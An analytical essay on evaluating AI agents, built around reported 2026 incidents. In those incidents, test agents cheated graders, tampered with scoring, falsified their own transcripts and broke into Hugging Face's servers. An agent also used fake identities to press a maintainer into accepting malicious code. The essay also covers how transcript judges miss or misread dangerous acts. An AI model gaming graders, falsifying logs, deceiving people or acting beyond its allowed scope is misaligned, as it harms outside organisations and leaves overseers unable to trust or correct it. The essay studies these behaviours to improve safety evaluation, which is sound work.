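In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. It also gave about 1,300 transcripts to two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

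The assigned task came from ExploitGym and required each agent to break into a program using one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Most of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. ExploitGym estimates that this affects about 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version had never been solved by any model.

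Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but on 8 July some of them found they could leave messages for one another on an internal server. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything.

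They had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a judge would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained without the specified flaw. Instead of simply submitting these flags, they spent days looking for a way to make the judge accept their cheats. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to tamper with the grading or with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that these attempts led to a general method.

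The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Agents got into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several parts of the network.

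The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol classified a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail.

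### The scores and the agents that risked failure

Neither report publishes the agents' scores. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not using a judge to read the transcripts, so any agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. They did not examine which flags the agents submitted. Many runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think something outside the runs shut them down. If so, these agents probably never submitted an answer.

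Some of the attacking agents therefore probably passed the task, while others failed. An agent that submitted the calculated flag would have received full marks without breaking into the program. If an agent's run was cut off, it would have scored zero, even if it had been directing an attack on a real company minutes earlier.

Some agents that were running out of budget knowingly put their own tasks at risk by volunteering for experiments that could crash their runs, because the results would help other agents cheat. Wijk and colleagues saw several of these runs crash or end early after the agents had given the group useful information. An evaluator could easily mistake such a crash for an infrastructure fault and discard the run.

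ExploitGym also scores each agent separately, but much of the danger here came from the group. The investigators believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Even accurate individual scores would not show this.

### Falsified transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These entries show a command that never ran or a result that the command did not produce. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appears to return "SPOOFTEST". They found no agent that had managed to erase earlier entries, but they can't rule out subtler falsification that they missed.

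OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts, unless the graders and monitors used different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators.

The agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely reasoned about deceiving people. But a person who later reads a falsified transcript will still be misled. Evaluators who use transcripts to find dangerous acts therefore need a record that the agent can't alter.

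### Who noticed, and the earlier warnings

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. OpenAI realized this on 20 July, after a security alert about agents' activity in its own systems. None of the agents reported the attack to a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered reporting what other agents were doing.

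There had been earlier signs. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get internet access by attacking an internal server. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym test that were misusing the same service, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

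In the failed attempt on 8 May, an agent tried to get around its isolation, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attempt did no damage, and a score for the spreadsheet task could not have recorded it. If OpenAI had recorded and investigated such attempts at the time, it might have realised sooner that its agents were likely to try again.

OpenAI also found that outcome scores had encouraged this behaviour during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. This kind of training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the model learned to take forbidden routes.

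### How to score a forbidden success

An evaluator who notices that an agent cheated still has to decide how to score the run. METR faced this decision in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person.

METR's estimate of the time horizon was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours when it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

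If cheating counts as failure, the result measures how well the agent does by permitted means. The result may underestimate the agent's ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly.

Excluding runs in which the agent cheated measures how often it succeeds when it follows the rules, but the remaining runs may not be typical. If the agent cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, excluding those runs removes ones that would otherwise have failed and makes the agent look more capable.

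If cheating counts as success, the result measures how often the agent can get the grader to accept its work by any means. That could be relevant to an attacker, who doesn't care about the rules either. But many cheats work only in a test, such as finding an answer file the evaluator left behind, and wouldn't help the agent against a real company.

An invented example shows why the scoring rule can make such a large difference. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and it succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30. Its odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. If *o* is the odds of success at 16 hours, the time horizon in hours is 16 × 2^(ln *o* / ln 1.5).

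| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Time horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40% | 8 hours | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 57% | 26 hours | about 71 hours |
| Counts as success | 70% | 68 hours | over 270 hours |

In the example, raising the success rate from 40% to 70% makes the time horizon more than eight times as long. The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it drops to 50% only on much longer tasks.

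METR does not consider any of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest because of a choice about scoring, and more runs of the same kind would not settle that choice. METR had also said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the estimates of 71 and 270 hours are far above that limit.

### The rejected code in AISI's test

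The off-task attack in the Hugging Face case worked, but the most serious off-task attacks in a test that AISI ran later the same month failed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, which compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and assigned them to solve the range, for instance by finding a protected piece of data. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters.

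AISI found 19 unsanctioned acts in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 committed 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol committed the other two in a single run. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that AISI did not name the remaining five models.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

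AISI learned of this on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The *Incident Report* does not give scores for the ten runs, so we can't assume the runs failed. Any score would have measured progress on the range, not the agent's dealings with the maintainer.

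The attack on the open-source project failed, but the agent had already completed several hazardous steps by itself. It had chosen a target, learned about the people involved, invented identities, written to a real person under false names and changed its approach when challenged. AISI never instructed its agents to deceive anyone, whereas in the CAPTCHA test of GPT-4, ARC Evals had supplied the fake name and told the model to hire somebody.

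The attempt did not show that the agent could persuade a careful maintainer or write malicious code that passes human review, which may be the bottlenecks in such an attack. But an attacker can approach many projects, so even a small chance of approval at each one could be enough. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

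Mythos 5 committed unsanctioned acts in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 21% is a poor estimate of how often a new run would go the same way, because the runs were not independent. Most of the acts came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

### Anthropic's breaches and a simulated attack

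Other off-task attacks on real organisations succeeded. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations while being tested on capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic says it had told Claude that the exercises were a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the misconfigured tests dated back to April, and that a malicious software package Mythos 5 created ran on 15 systems.

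An agent that breaches a real company's server after mistaking it for its target could still pass or fail the task. It won't find the flag on that server, but it might find it elsewhere before the run ends. The grader would record only whether the agent found the flag.

These breaches are strong evidence of capability, because the agents broke into real systems rather than practice targets. They are weaker evidence of a willingness to attack real organisations. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Claude treated the systems as part of the exercise because the prompt ruled out internet access and set no limits on what it could attack. But the Institute also says that the model continued after flagging a problem in its own reasoning. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's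 staff.

More organisations have since reported such cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes disclosures that AISI and another testing organisation made on the same day. Some of the reported attempts compromised outside systems.

Evaluators can use a simulation to count off-task attacks without putting anyone at risk. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra this way, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of its runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for this attack, and its targets were outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of its runs. These figures don't measure success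 at the assigned task, which a model could have completed or failed in the same run.

The increase could be due to capability, propensity or both. The share of runs with a completed off-task attack equals the share in which the agent tries one, multiplied by how often those attempts succeed. GPT-6 Astra would reach about 29% if it tried in 30% of its runs and nearly always succeeded, or if it tried in 90% and succeeded about a third of the time. A developer would respond differently to these two cases. An evaluator has to count failed off-task attacks as well to tell them apart, because a count of completed attacks alone is another outcome score.

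### Whether the test conditions were too unusual

The testers and developers point out that these conditions were unusual. They had switched off safeguards. AISI's agents had open internet access, Anthropic's had it by mistake, and many of OpenAI's had tasks that nobody could solve. In some of AISI's runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the range as unsolvable without going beyond the task.

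Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and AISI is a government body that had to report on its own test. These facts are hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, reported by the legal news service Out-Law, of a publicity stunt by the developers.

The objection about unusual conditions is strong if we want to know how often agents will do such things in ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than 100 times lower with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product than with its lighter research set-up. The impossible tasks also mattered, since the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An estimate of how often released products do such things would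 probably be far too high if it were based on the July runs.

But agents have also attempted such acts under more ordinary conditions. The agent that attacked an internal server on 8 May was supposed to be filling in a spreadsheet. Some of AISI's agents took unsanctioned action even though they had instructions sufficient to solve the range properly. Irregular built a simulated company where agents did routine work such as researching documents and maintaining backups, and in some situations these agents turned to hacking. Irregular is a commercial evaluator and built the network to look for this behaviour, so its result shows that the behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

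A low rate can matter if people use the agents often enough. Suppose an agent attacks outside systems in 20% of tests, and safeguards reduce this to 0.2% in ordinary use. A million comparable tasks would still produce about 2,000 attacks, although monitoring might stop many of them. OpenAI reports that its review system for risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

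The objection is much weaker when applied to what the agents can do. Switching off a filter doesn't teach a model to hack, and an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look elsewhere but not the skill to break in. A criminal would tell the agent to attack, give it internet access, and either try to get around its safeguards or choose a model that has none. The testers' permissive conditions are therefore fairly close to the ones a determined attacker would create.

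The resources in the Hugging Face case were less typical. Hundreds of agents worked together, some with enough budget to run for days, and OpenAI says some had far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer. The incident shows what a large, well-resourced group of agents can do, whereas a single agent on a small budget might have made no progress. The agents also started from credentials that other people had left exposed, although a criminal could have found these too. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first got in, so the attack doesn't show that they could have kept their access once the company responded.

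Off-task acts can support a claim that an agent has a dangerous capability, but their absence is very weak evidence that it lacks one. AISI found no unsanctioned acts in 112 of its 122 runs. Those agents may have been unable to deceive a maintainer or attack an outside system, or they may have had no reason to try, since nobody had asked them to. A developer therefore can't use those 112 runs to claim that the models lack the ability.

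## Finding dangerous acts in transcripts

Because scores leave out most dangerous acts, evaluators have to look for them in the transcripts. A large test can produce thousands of transcripts, so people usually read a sample and have a language model search the rest. The search can fail because the model overlooks an act or because the act isn't in the transcript.

### What a pass or fail leaves out

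Kirgis and colleagues object to relying on scores alone because, on the way to an answer, an agent may take a shortcut, show a dangerous capability and still fail, or do harm that a correct answer conceals. They describe three threats to the conclusions people draw from scores:

- The score may not reflect the agent's ability (internal validity). An agent that finds the answer online scores too high, and one with a missing tool scores too low.
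- The ability may not carry over to real use (external validity). METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.
- The score may hide harmful acts (safety evaluation). A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project's code.

The argument is sound, but the paper gives few examples of dangerous acts in failed runs. Its table collects cases from METR, AISI and others, but several of the harmful ones are costly mistakes in ordinary work, such as refunding a customer more than double the correct amount. In another study it cites, nearly 40% of *successful* web tasks involved policy violations. The closest case is OpenAI's o3, which searched a coding task's metadata for a leaked solution and didn't find one. That is evidence that the model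 will try to cheat, but not that it has a dangerous skill. The attack on Hugging Face, two months after the paper, supports its claim much better.

### Choosing a question and checking the log

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for reviewing transcripts:

1. Decide what the review is meant to test.
2. Check that the log contains everything the review needs.
3. Write a rubric, and compare the resulting labels with human labels on runs that nobody used to write it.
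4. Compare the labels with the outcomes.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, turn similar advice into a detailed procedure.

The question asked of each transcript has to be specific. Two readers could disagree about whether an agent "did anything dangerous", but they can usually agree on whether it sent commands to a machine outside the permitted network. Which errors matter depends on the evaluator's purpose. If an evaluator wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, a few confirmed cases may be enough. These cases are rare, so a person can check each one, and the evaluator should concentrate on not missing any. An evaluator who wants to estimate how a behaviour affects success has to worry about false alarms too, because both false alarms and missed cases would bias the estimate.

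Next, the evaluator checks that the log includes the full instructions and the tool outputs. A reader can't tell whether an act was out of bounds without the instructions, which may be spread across the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider's own prompt. Tool outputs show what other information the model was given. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, researchers discovered only later that error messages had shown the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". The model could have inferred from this that it was being tested.

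Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs at this stage of their worked example. That is reasonable for a study of refusals but a bad default in a search for dangerous acts. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped mid-run, so this filter could have removed some of the most important transcripts.

### Reading a sample and writing the rubric

Evaluators should read some transcripts before automating anything. A random sample may not be enough. If 1% of runs contain a dangerous act, a random sample of 100 transcripts will include no such act about 37% of the time. Dubois and colleagues suggest also choosing runs of different lengths, runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and runs where the agent failed an easy task after solving harder ones. A reader can cover more runs by reading only the start and end of some, or about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment.

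In one example, researchers saw unexpectedly low scores on hacking tasks and looked for refusals by searching the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found some refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. A word search for dangerous acts would probably miss more, since an agent can attack a server without calling it an attack.

One group of researchers wrote a rubric, a written procedure for labelling a transcript, and gave it to a language model acting as a judge. The rubric had four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. The researchers recommend including examples of what does and doesn't count, and an "other" category for unexpected behaviour. The judge should explain its reasoning before giving a label, and cite the relevant passage because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the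 transcript. Long transcripts may need splitting, since models tend to overlook material in the middle.

In trials of the rubric on ten transcripts, and then ten more, the judge sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript. Judges can also refuse to assess a transcript. This could easily happen with the most dangerous ones, so evaluators should treat refused transcripts as unread, not as safe.

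To validate the labels, a researcher labelled a set of transcripts by hand. On 400 samples, the judge's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of real cases it found, was 0.998 out of 1. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge but reports this score for Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model earned it. The researchers also found that some agents had abandoned the task after claiming it was unsolvable, and they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. After such a change, the evaluator needs new transcripts for the final check, because the rubric may fit only the transcripts used to revise it.

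Refusals are common and often explicit. The near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a judge would find rare dangerous acts, especially ones that nobody described in the rubric.

### Model judges on tau-Bench

Kirgis and colleagues tested their own method on tau-Bench Airline, which has 50 customer-service tasks. An agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow the airline's policy. They compared 13 models by estimated pass^5, the chance that an agent solves a task in all five attempts.

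The researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never solved, or that stronger models failed relatively often. They then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read failed runs and judge whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. They also checked all 50 tasks by hand and found faults in 25. The expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy in nine tasks, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or grader was wrong in eight.

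Removing these faulty tasks, which made up half the benchmark, raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been only about 1.6%. The rubric covered only failed runs, so it couldn't reveal tasks that agents passed undeservedly, and the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade. The transcripts showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The two had similar pass^5 scores, so a company choosing between them by score alone would have missed this difference.

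The study also measured how well the judges identified the faulty tasks. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that are flagged. The table compares the flags from each judge, and from a separate manual review by a team at Amazon, with the researchers' manual labels.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
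| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The two human teams disagreed about 9 of the 50 tasks, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the manual labels. The judges missed very few faulty tasks but raised many false alarms. These figures come from a search for faulty tasks, so the same judges may not find 92% or 96% of dangerous acts.

### Why the search should accept false alarms

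Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is. Half the tau-Bench tasks were faulty, whereas dangerous acts are usually much rarer. Suppose an evaluator has 6,390 transcripts, as many as in AISI's study of hacking tasks, and 1% of them (64) contain a dangerous act. A judge with a recall of 92% finds 59 of these. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 6,326 harmless transcripts, it raises 316 false alarms, so only 16% of its flags are correct.

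The evaluator could make the judge stricter. The second row shows what might happen.

| Judge | Dangerous runs found | Dangerous runs missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 92%, false alarm rate 5% | 59 | 5 | 316 | 16% |
| Recall 60%, false alarm rate 0.5% | 38 | 26 | 32 | 54% |

The stricter judge is worse for this purpose, although it looks more accurate. A missed act could lead a developer to claim that a model lacks an ability it has already shown, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check because the judge has cited the passage. At ten minutes each, checking all 375 flags from the first judge would take about 63 hours. Even with so many false alarms, the first judge saves a lot of work, because reading 375 randomly chosen transcripts would turn up only about four of the dangerous ones.

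An evaluator can accept only so many false alarms. On tau-Bench, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, or 48%. At that rate, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in the invented case, and people would have to check nearly half of the transcripts. A second judge could re-examine the flagged runs with a narrower rubric, but it might discard some correct flags.

Misses are much harder to measure than false alarms. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people also read some of the transcripts the judge did not flag. This is worth doing, but it is a weak check when the behaviour is rare. In the invented case, five dangerous runs remain among 6,015 unflagged ones, and a reader who samples 300 at random will miss all five about 77% of the time.

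Evaluators can better estimate how often a judge misses dangerous acts by adding transcripts that they know contain them. If the judge finds all of 30 such cases, its true miss rate is probably below 10%. The test cases should vary in wording, length and method, because obvious ones would make the judge look better than it is.

### Comparing the labels with the outcomes

Once the labels are reliable, the evaluator counts how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs separately. Kirgis and colleagues point out that cheating found almost entirely in failed runs is not a major reason to think a score is too high. The same pattern would be much more worrying for dangerous acts, because the pass rate would not reveal them.

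Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made the largest set of such comparisons in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. They then used GPT-5 to label 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks.

In their results, agents violated an explicit instruction in 67.0% of failed tasks on AssistantBench, which tests web research, and in 62.8% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. These violations are signs of careless work and almost no evidence of danger. The AssistantBench rubric looked for answers that the agent had not properly researched, and the CORE-Bench rubric looked for reports with the wrong labels or data types. Agents also did these things in 44.7% and 28.1% of successful tasks, respectively.

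The results on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, are more useful because they show ability that the final scores missed. Every model solved fewer than 10% of the full tasks. Agents that wrote tests for their own code and passed them solved at least one part of the task in 50.2% of runs, compared with 26.9% for the others. The tests may not have caused the difference, because easier problems make both a passed test and a partial solution more likely. Still, an evaluator could see from the transcripts that some failing agents were working competently.

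Kapoor and colleagues also found acts that would have been costly in real use. On an airline task, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. They note that web benchmarks would give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a customer's card details while failing the task.

People checked 116 of the judge's flags across three rubrics and found that 87% to 100% were correct, depending on the rubric. They did not measure how much the judge missed, because missed cases are hard to find in long transcripts. This is understandable for a leaderboard, but in a danger test it would leave the more serious error, missing a dangerous act, unmeasured.

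### Judges that overlook unfinished harm

A judge can read the whole transcript and still make the same mistake as an outcome score. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how public bodies from several countries and the European Commission saw this when they tested two agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The tests covered nine languages and used simulated tools so that no real person could be harmed. An agent given a malicious request passed only if it refused outright, and failed if it carried out any or all of it.

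Human annotators and two judge models labelled the runs. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. In some runs, the agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. The humans marked these runs as failures, but some judges passed them because the agent had not finished. In another case, a judge recognised that the agent had started the task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

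The instructions had listed partial execution as a failure, so stating the rule was not enough. Evaluators could instead ask separately whether the agent started, which steps it completed and whether it finished. Dubois and colleagues report that splitting a complex judgment may make labels more reliable, though findings differ.

Technical failures also made many runs hard to interpret. When a tool broke, annotators often couldn't tell whether the agent would have gone on to do harm. An evaluator should record these cases as unknown, because a later model with fewer tool errors might complete the harmful act.

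Seah and colleagues conclude that what an agent does during a task matters as much as the outcome, and that its reasoning may reveal unsafe intentions even when no harm results. Their numbers are less certain than that conclusion, because each agent attempted each of the 156 tasks per language only once and people disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether sending personal data to a doctor is harmful.

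### Automated checklists

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) automates the approach of asking many small questions. A language model writes a checklist for each task from the instructions and the grader's code, before seeing any runs. A judge then marks each item as met, not met or undecidable. The score is the number of items met divided by the number the judge could decide.

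The judge counts only tool outputs and file contents as evidence. If an agent says it has saved a file but the log doesn't show the file, the judge marks the item as not met or undecidable. On one spreadsheet task, three failed runs had the same outcome score but met three, five and all nine of the nine items.

People also chose the better of two runs on the same task. The checklist score agreed with their choice 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% when the same judge model gave each run a single overall score. To test whether the judge was using the evidence, the researchers took items it had marked as met and replaced the key evidence with a plausible wrong value. The judge changed its answer in 78.1% of cases, but in the rest it still gave credit that the log no longer supported.

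These checklists could greatly reduce the work of giving partial credit, since nobody has to write one for every task. Like hand-written checkpoints, they would miss off-task acts, so an evaluator would need a separate list of forbidden acts, judged by the same rules about evidence and undecidable items.

### Missing and altered evidence

When Qin and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench, the judge couldn't decide 42.1% of the items from the logs. In 58 of the 74 pairs it could compare, the successful and unsuccessful runs received the same score. A better judge might decide a few more items, but it couldn't decide those for which the necessary evidence was never logged.

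False evidence is a more serious problem. A judge that relies on tool outputs and ignores an agent's claims can still be misled if the outputs are fake, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts. Qin and colleagues warn that if developers used checklist scores as training rewards, agents might learn to fabricate tool outputs to satisfy the checklist. Network logs kept on a separate machine would help evaluators detect fabricated evidence.

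### Cost and access

Reviewing transcripts is expensive, and the money could instead pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that it still costs less than running the agents, because an agent processes its growing transcript at every step while a judge model reads it only a few times. For example, if an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, it processes about 20 million tokens. A judge model that reads the final transcript once processes 200,000, or 1% of that. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the gap, and the calculation leaves out human checking, which may cost more than the judge model.

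Another objection is that someone must then evaluate the judge, and perhaps the judge's evaluator too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one behaviour in a text is much easier than acting coherently for thousands of steps, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still read transcripts well. The joint testing exercise suggests that this view is too optimistic for harmful acts, at least with the two judges it used. People can avoid needing an endless chain of evaluators by checking a sample themselves, but only if the sample includes enough real cases.

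Outsiders can't do any of this if the developer withholds the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues published all of theirs, but transcripts of tests for dangerous capabilities may contain working attacks, trade secrets and personal data. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access. Developers should be careful about what they remove, because if they delete the names of the machines an agent contacted, for instance, a reviewer may not be able to tell whether the agent attacked its assigned target or somebody else's server.

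## What to record from failed attempts and how to use it in decisions

The people who decide whether to release a model rarely read its transcripts. They and many outside reviewers read summaries instead. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal report. If a summary gives only a pass rate, its readers can't learn that an agent stalled just before the end or attacked something outside its task. A short record of each failed attempt would give them that information.

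### The fields of the record

| Field | What the evaluator enters | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest checkpoint | The last step the agent completed | Treating a run that nearly finished like one that never started |
| Status of each step | Passed, failed or not reached | Counting an untried step as evidence of inability |
| Cause of failure | Lack of skill, refusal, broken tool, exhausted budget or unknown | Blaming the agent's ability for a fault in the test |
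| Rerun | What the evaluator changed, and the result | Accepting an excuse that nobody tested |
| Help given | Every hint, correction or password, and the step where the agent received it | Crediting the agent with somebody else's work |
| Budget used | Tokens, time and cost, and whether the run ended at the limit | Mistaking an interrupted run for a completed failure |
| Off-task acts | What the agent did outside its scope, whether it worked and how severe it was | Overlooking an attack because nobody assigned it |
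| Best run and mean | Both figures, for all attempts at the task | Hiding one strong run in an average, or presenting it as typical |

Evaluators already report some of these fields. For "The Last Ones", AISI publishes the mean number of steps, the range from the worst run to the best, the number of runs and the token budget. Anthropic gave the furthest step any run reached on "Doing Life". ARC Evals described its help to GPT-4 in detail, though in a separate account. AISI's report on the attempt to insert malicious code lists the off-task acts but not the scores of the runs they came from.

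The rest draws together lessons from these tests and is not established practice. It adds a separate mark for steps the agent never reached, a note on whether a rerun confirmed the cause, and a space next to the score for off-task acts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also logging the grader's input, instructions and decision, so a reviewer can check whether the run really failed.

An evaluator should mark a step "failed" only if the agent tried it. In a strict attack chain, a run has at most one failed step, and every later step is "not reached". If the agent finds a way around a step, the evaluator should also mark that step "not reached" and note the route the agent took.

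How much a set of failures shows about an agent's ability to complete a hazardous step depends on how many attempts reached that step. Suppose an agent fails ten attempts at a task, but only two reach the hazardous step and fail there. If all ten were counted as failures at that step, the 95% upper bound on the agent's success rate there would be 26%. Counting only the two that reached it raises the bound to 78%. If no attempt reached the step, the bound is 100%, because the test gave no evidence about it.

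Evaluators could rate the severity of off-task acts on two scales from METR (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user allowed, for instance by breaking out of its test environment. Deceptiveness covers what it did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Both scales describe conduct, so evaluators who want evidence of capability should also record how difficult the act was. An agent that enters a forbidden server with a password from a public web page may have overreached as far as one that gets in by discovering a new flaw, but it has shown much less skill.

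Off-task acts belong in the record even if they fail. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public collection of reports on agents' activity online, already includes some. One entry from October 2026 describes how agents built on several companies' models tried to get past registration and bot checks during benchmark runs. Transluce included it without establishing that any attempt succeeded.

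### The record for "Cooling Tower"

Claude Mythos Preview's first failure on "Cooling Tower", the simulated industrial control system, shows how much a published result can leave out. The entries below come from AISI's public accounts.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Not completed; number of attempts unknown |
| Furthest checkpoint | In the ordinary IT sections; exact step unknown |
| IT steps | At least one failed; number passed unknown |
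| Industrial-control steps | Not reached |
| Cause of failure | Unknown |
| Rerun | None reported for this version |
| Help given | AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access; any other help unknown |
| Budget used | Limit of 100 million tokens; amount used unknown |
| Off-task acts | Unknown |
| Best run and mean | Unknown |

A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the range, but that doesn't count as a rerun because the model had changed. The token limit may have caused the earlier failure, since AISI reports that the April version's results on its ranges were still improving at 100 million tokens. The model may also have lacked a hacking skill, and it isn't clear from the published account which of the two stopped it.

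The entry for off-task acts is "unknown" instead of "none" because AISI did not say whether it looked for any. An evaluator who writes "none found" should also say how they searched.

AISI could probably fill most of these gaps from its own logs with little effort. It published much more about "The Last Ones", where the model succeeded, than about "Cooling Tower", where it failed. That is a natural choice for a short post about a model's new abilities, but a developer who wanted to claim that the model can't attack industrial systems would need the missing entries.

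### What company frameworks ask for

AI companies' safety frameworks define thresholds by what a model could do, or help someone do, in the real world. A model can therefore cross a threshold without finishing any particular test. How much a failed attempt counts depends on the wording of the threshold.

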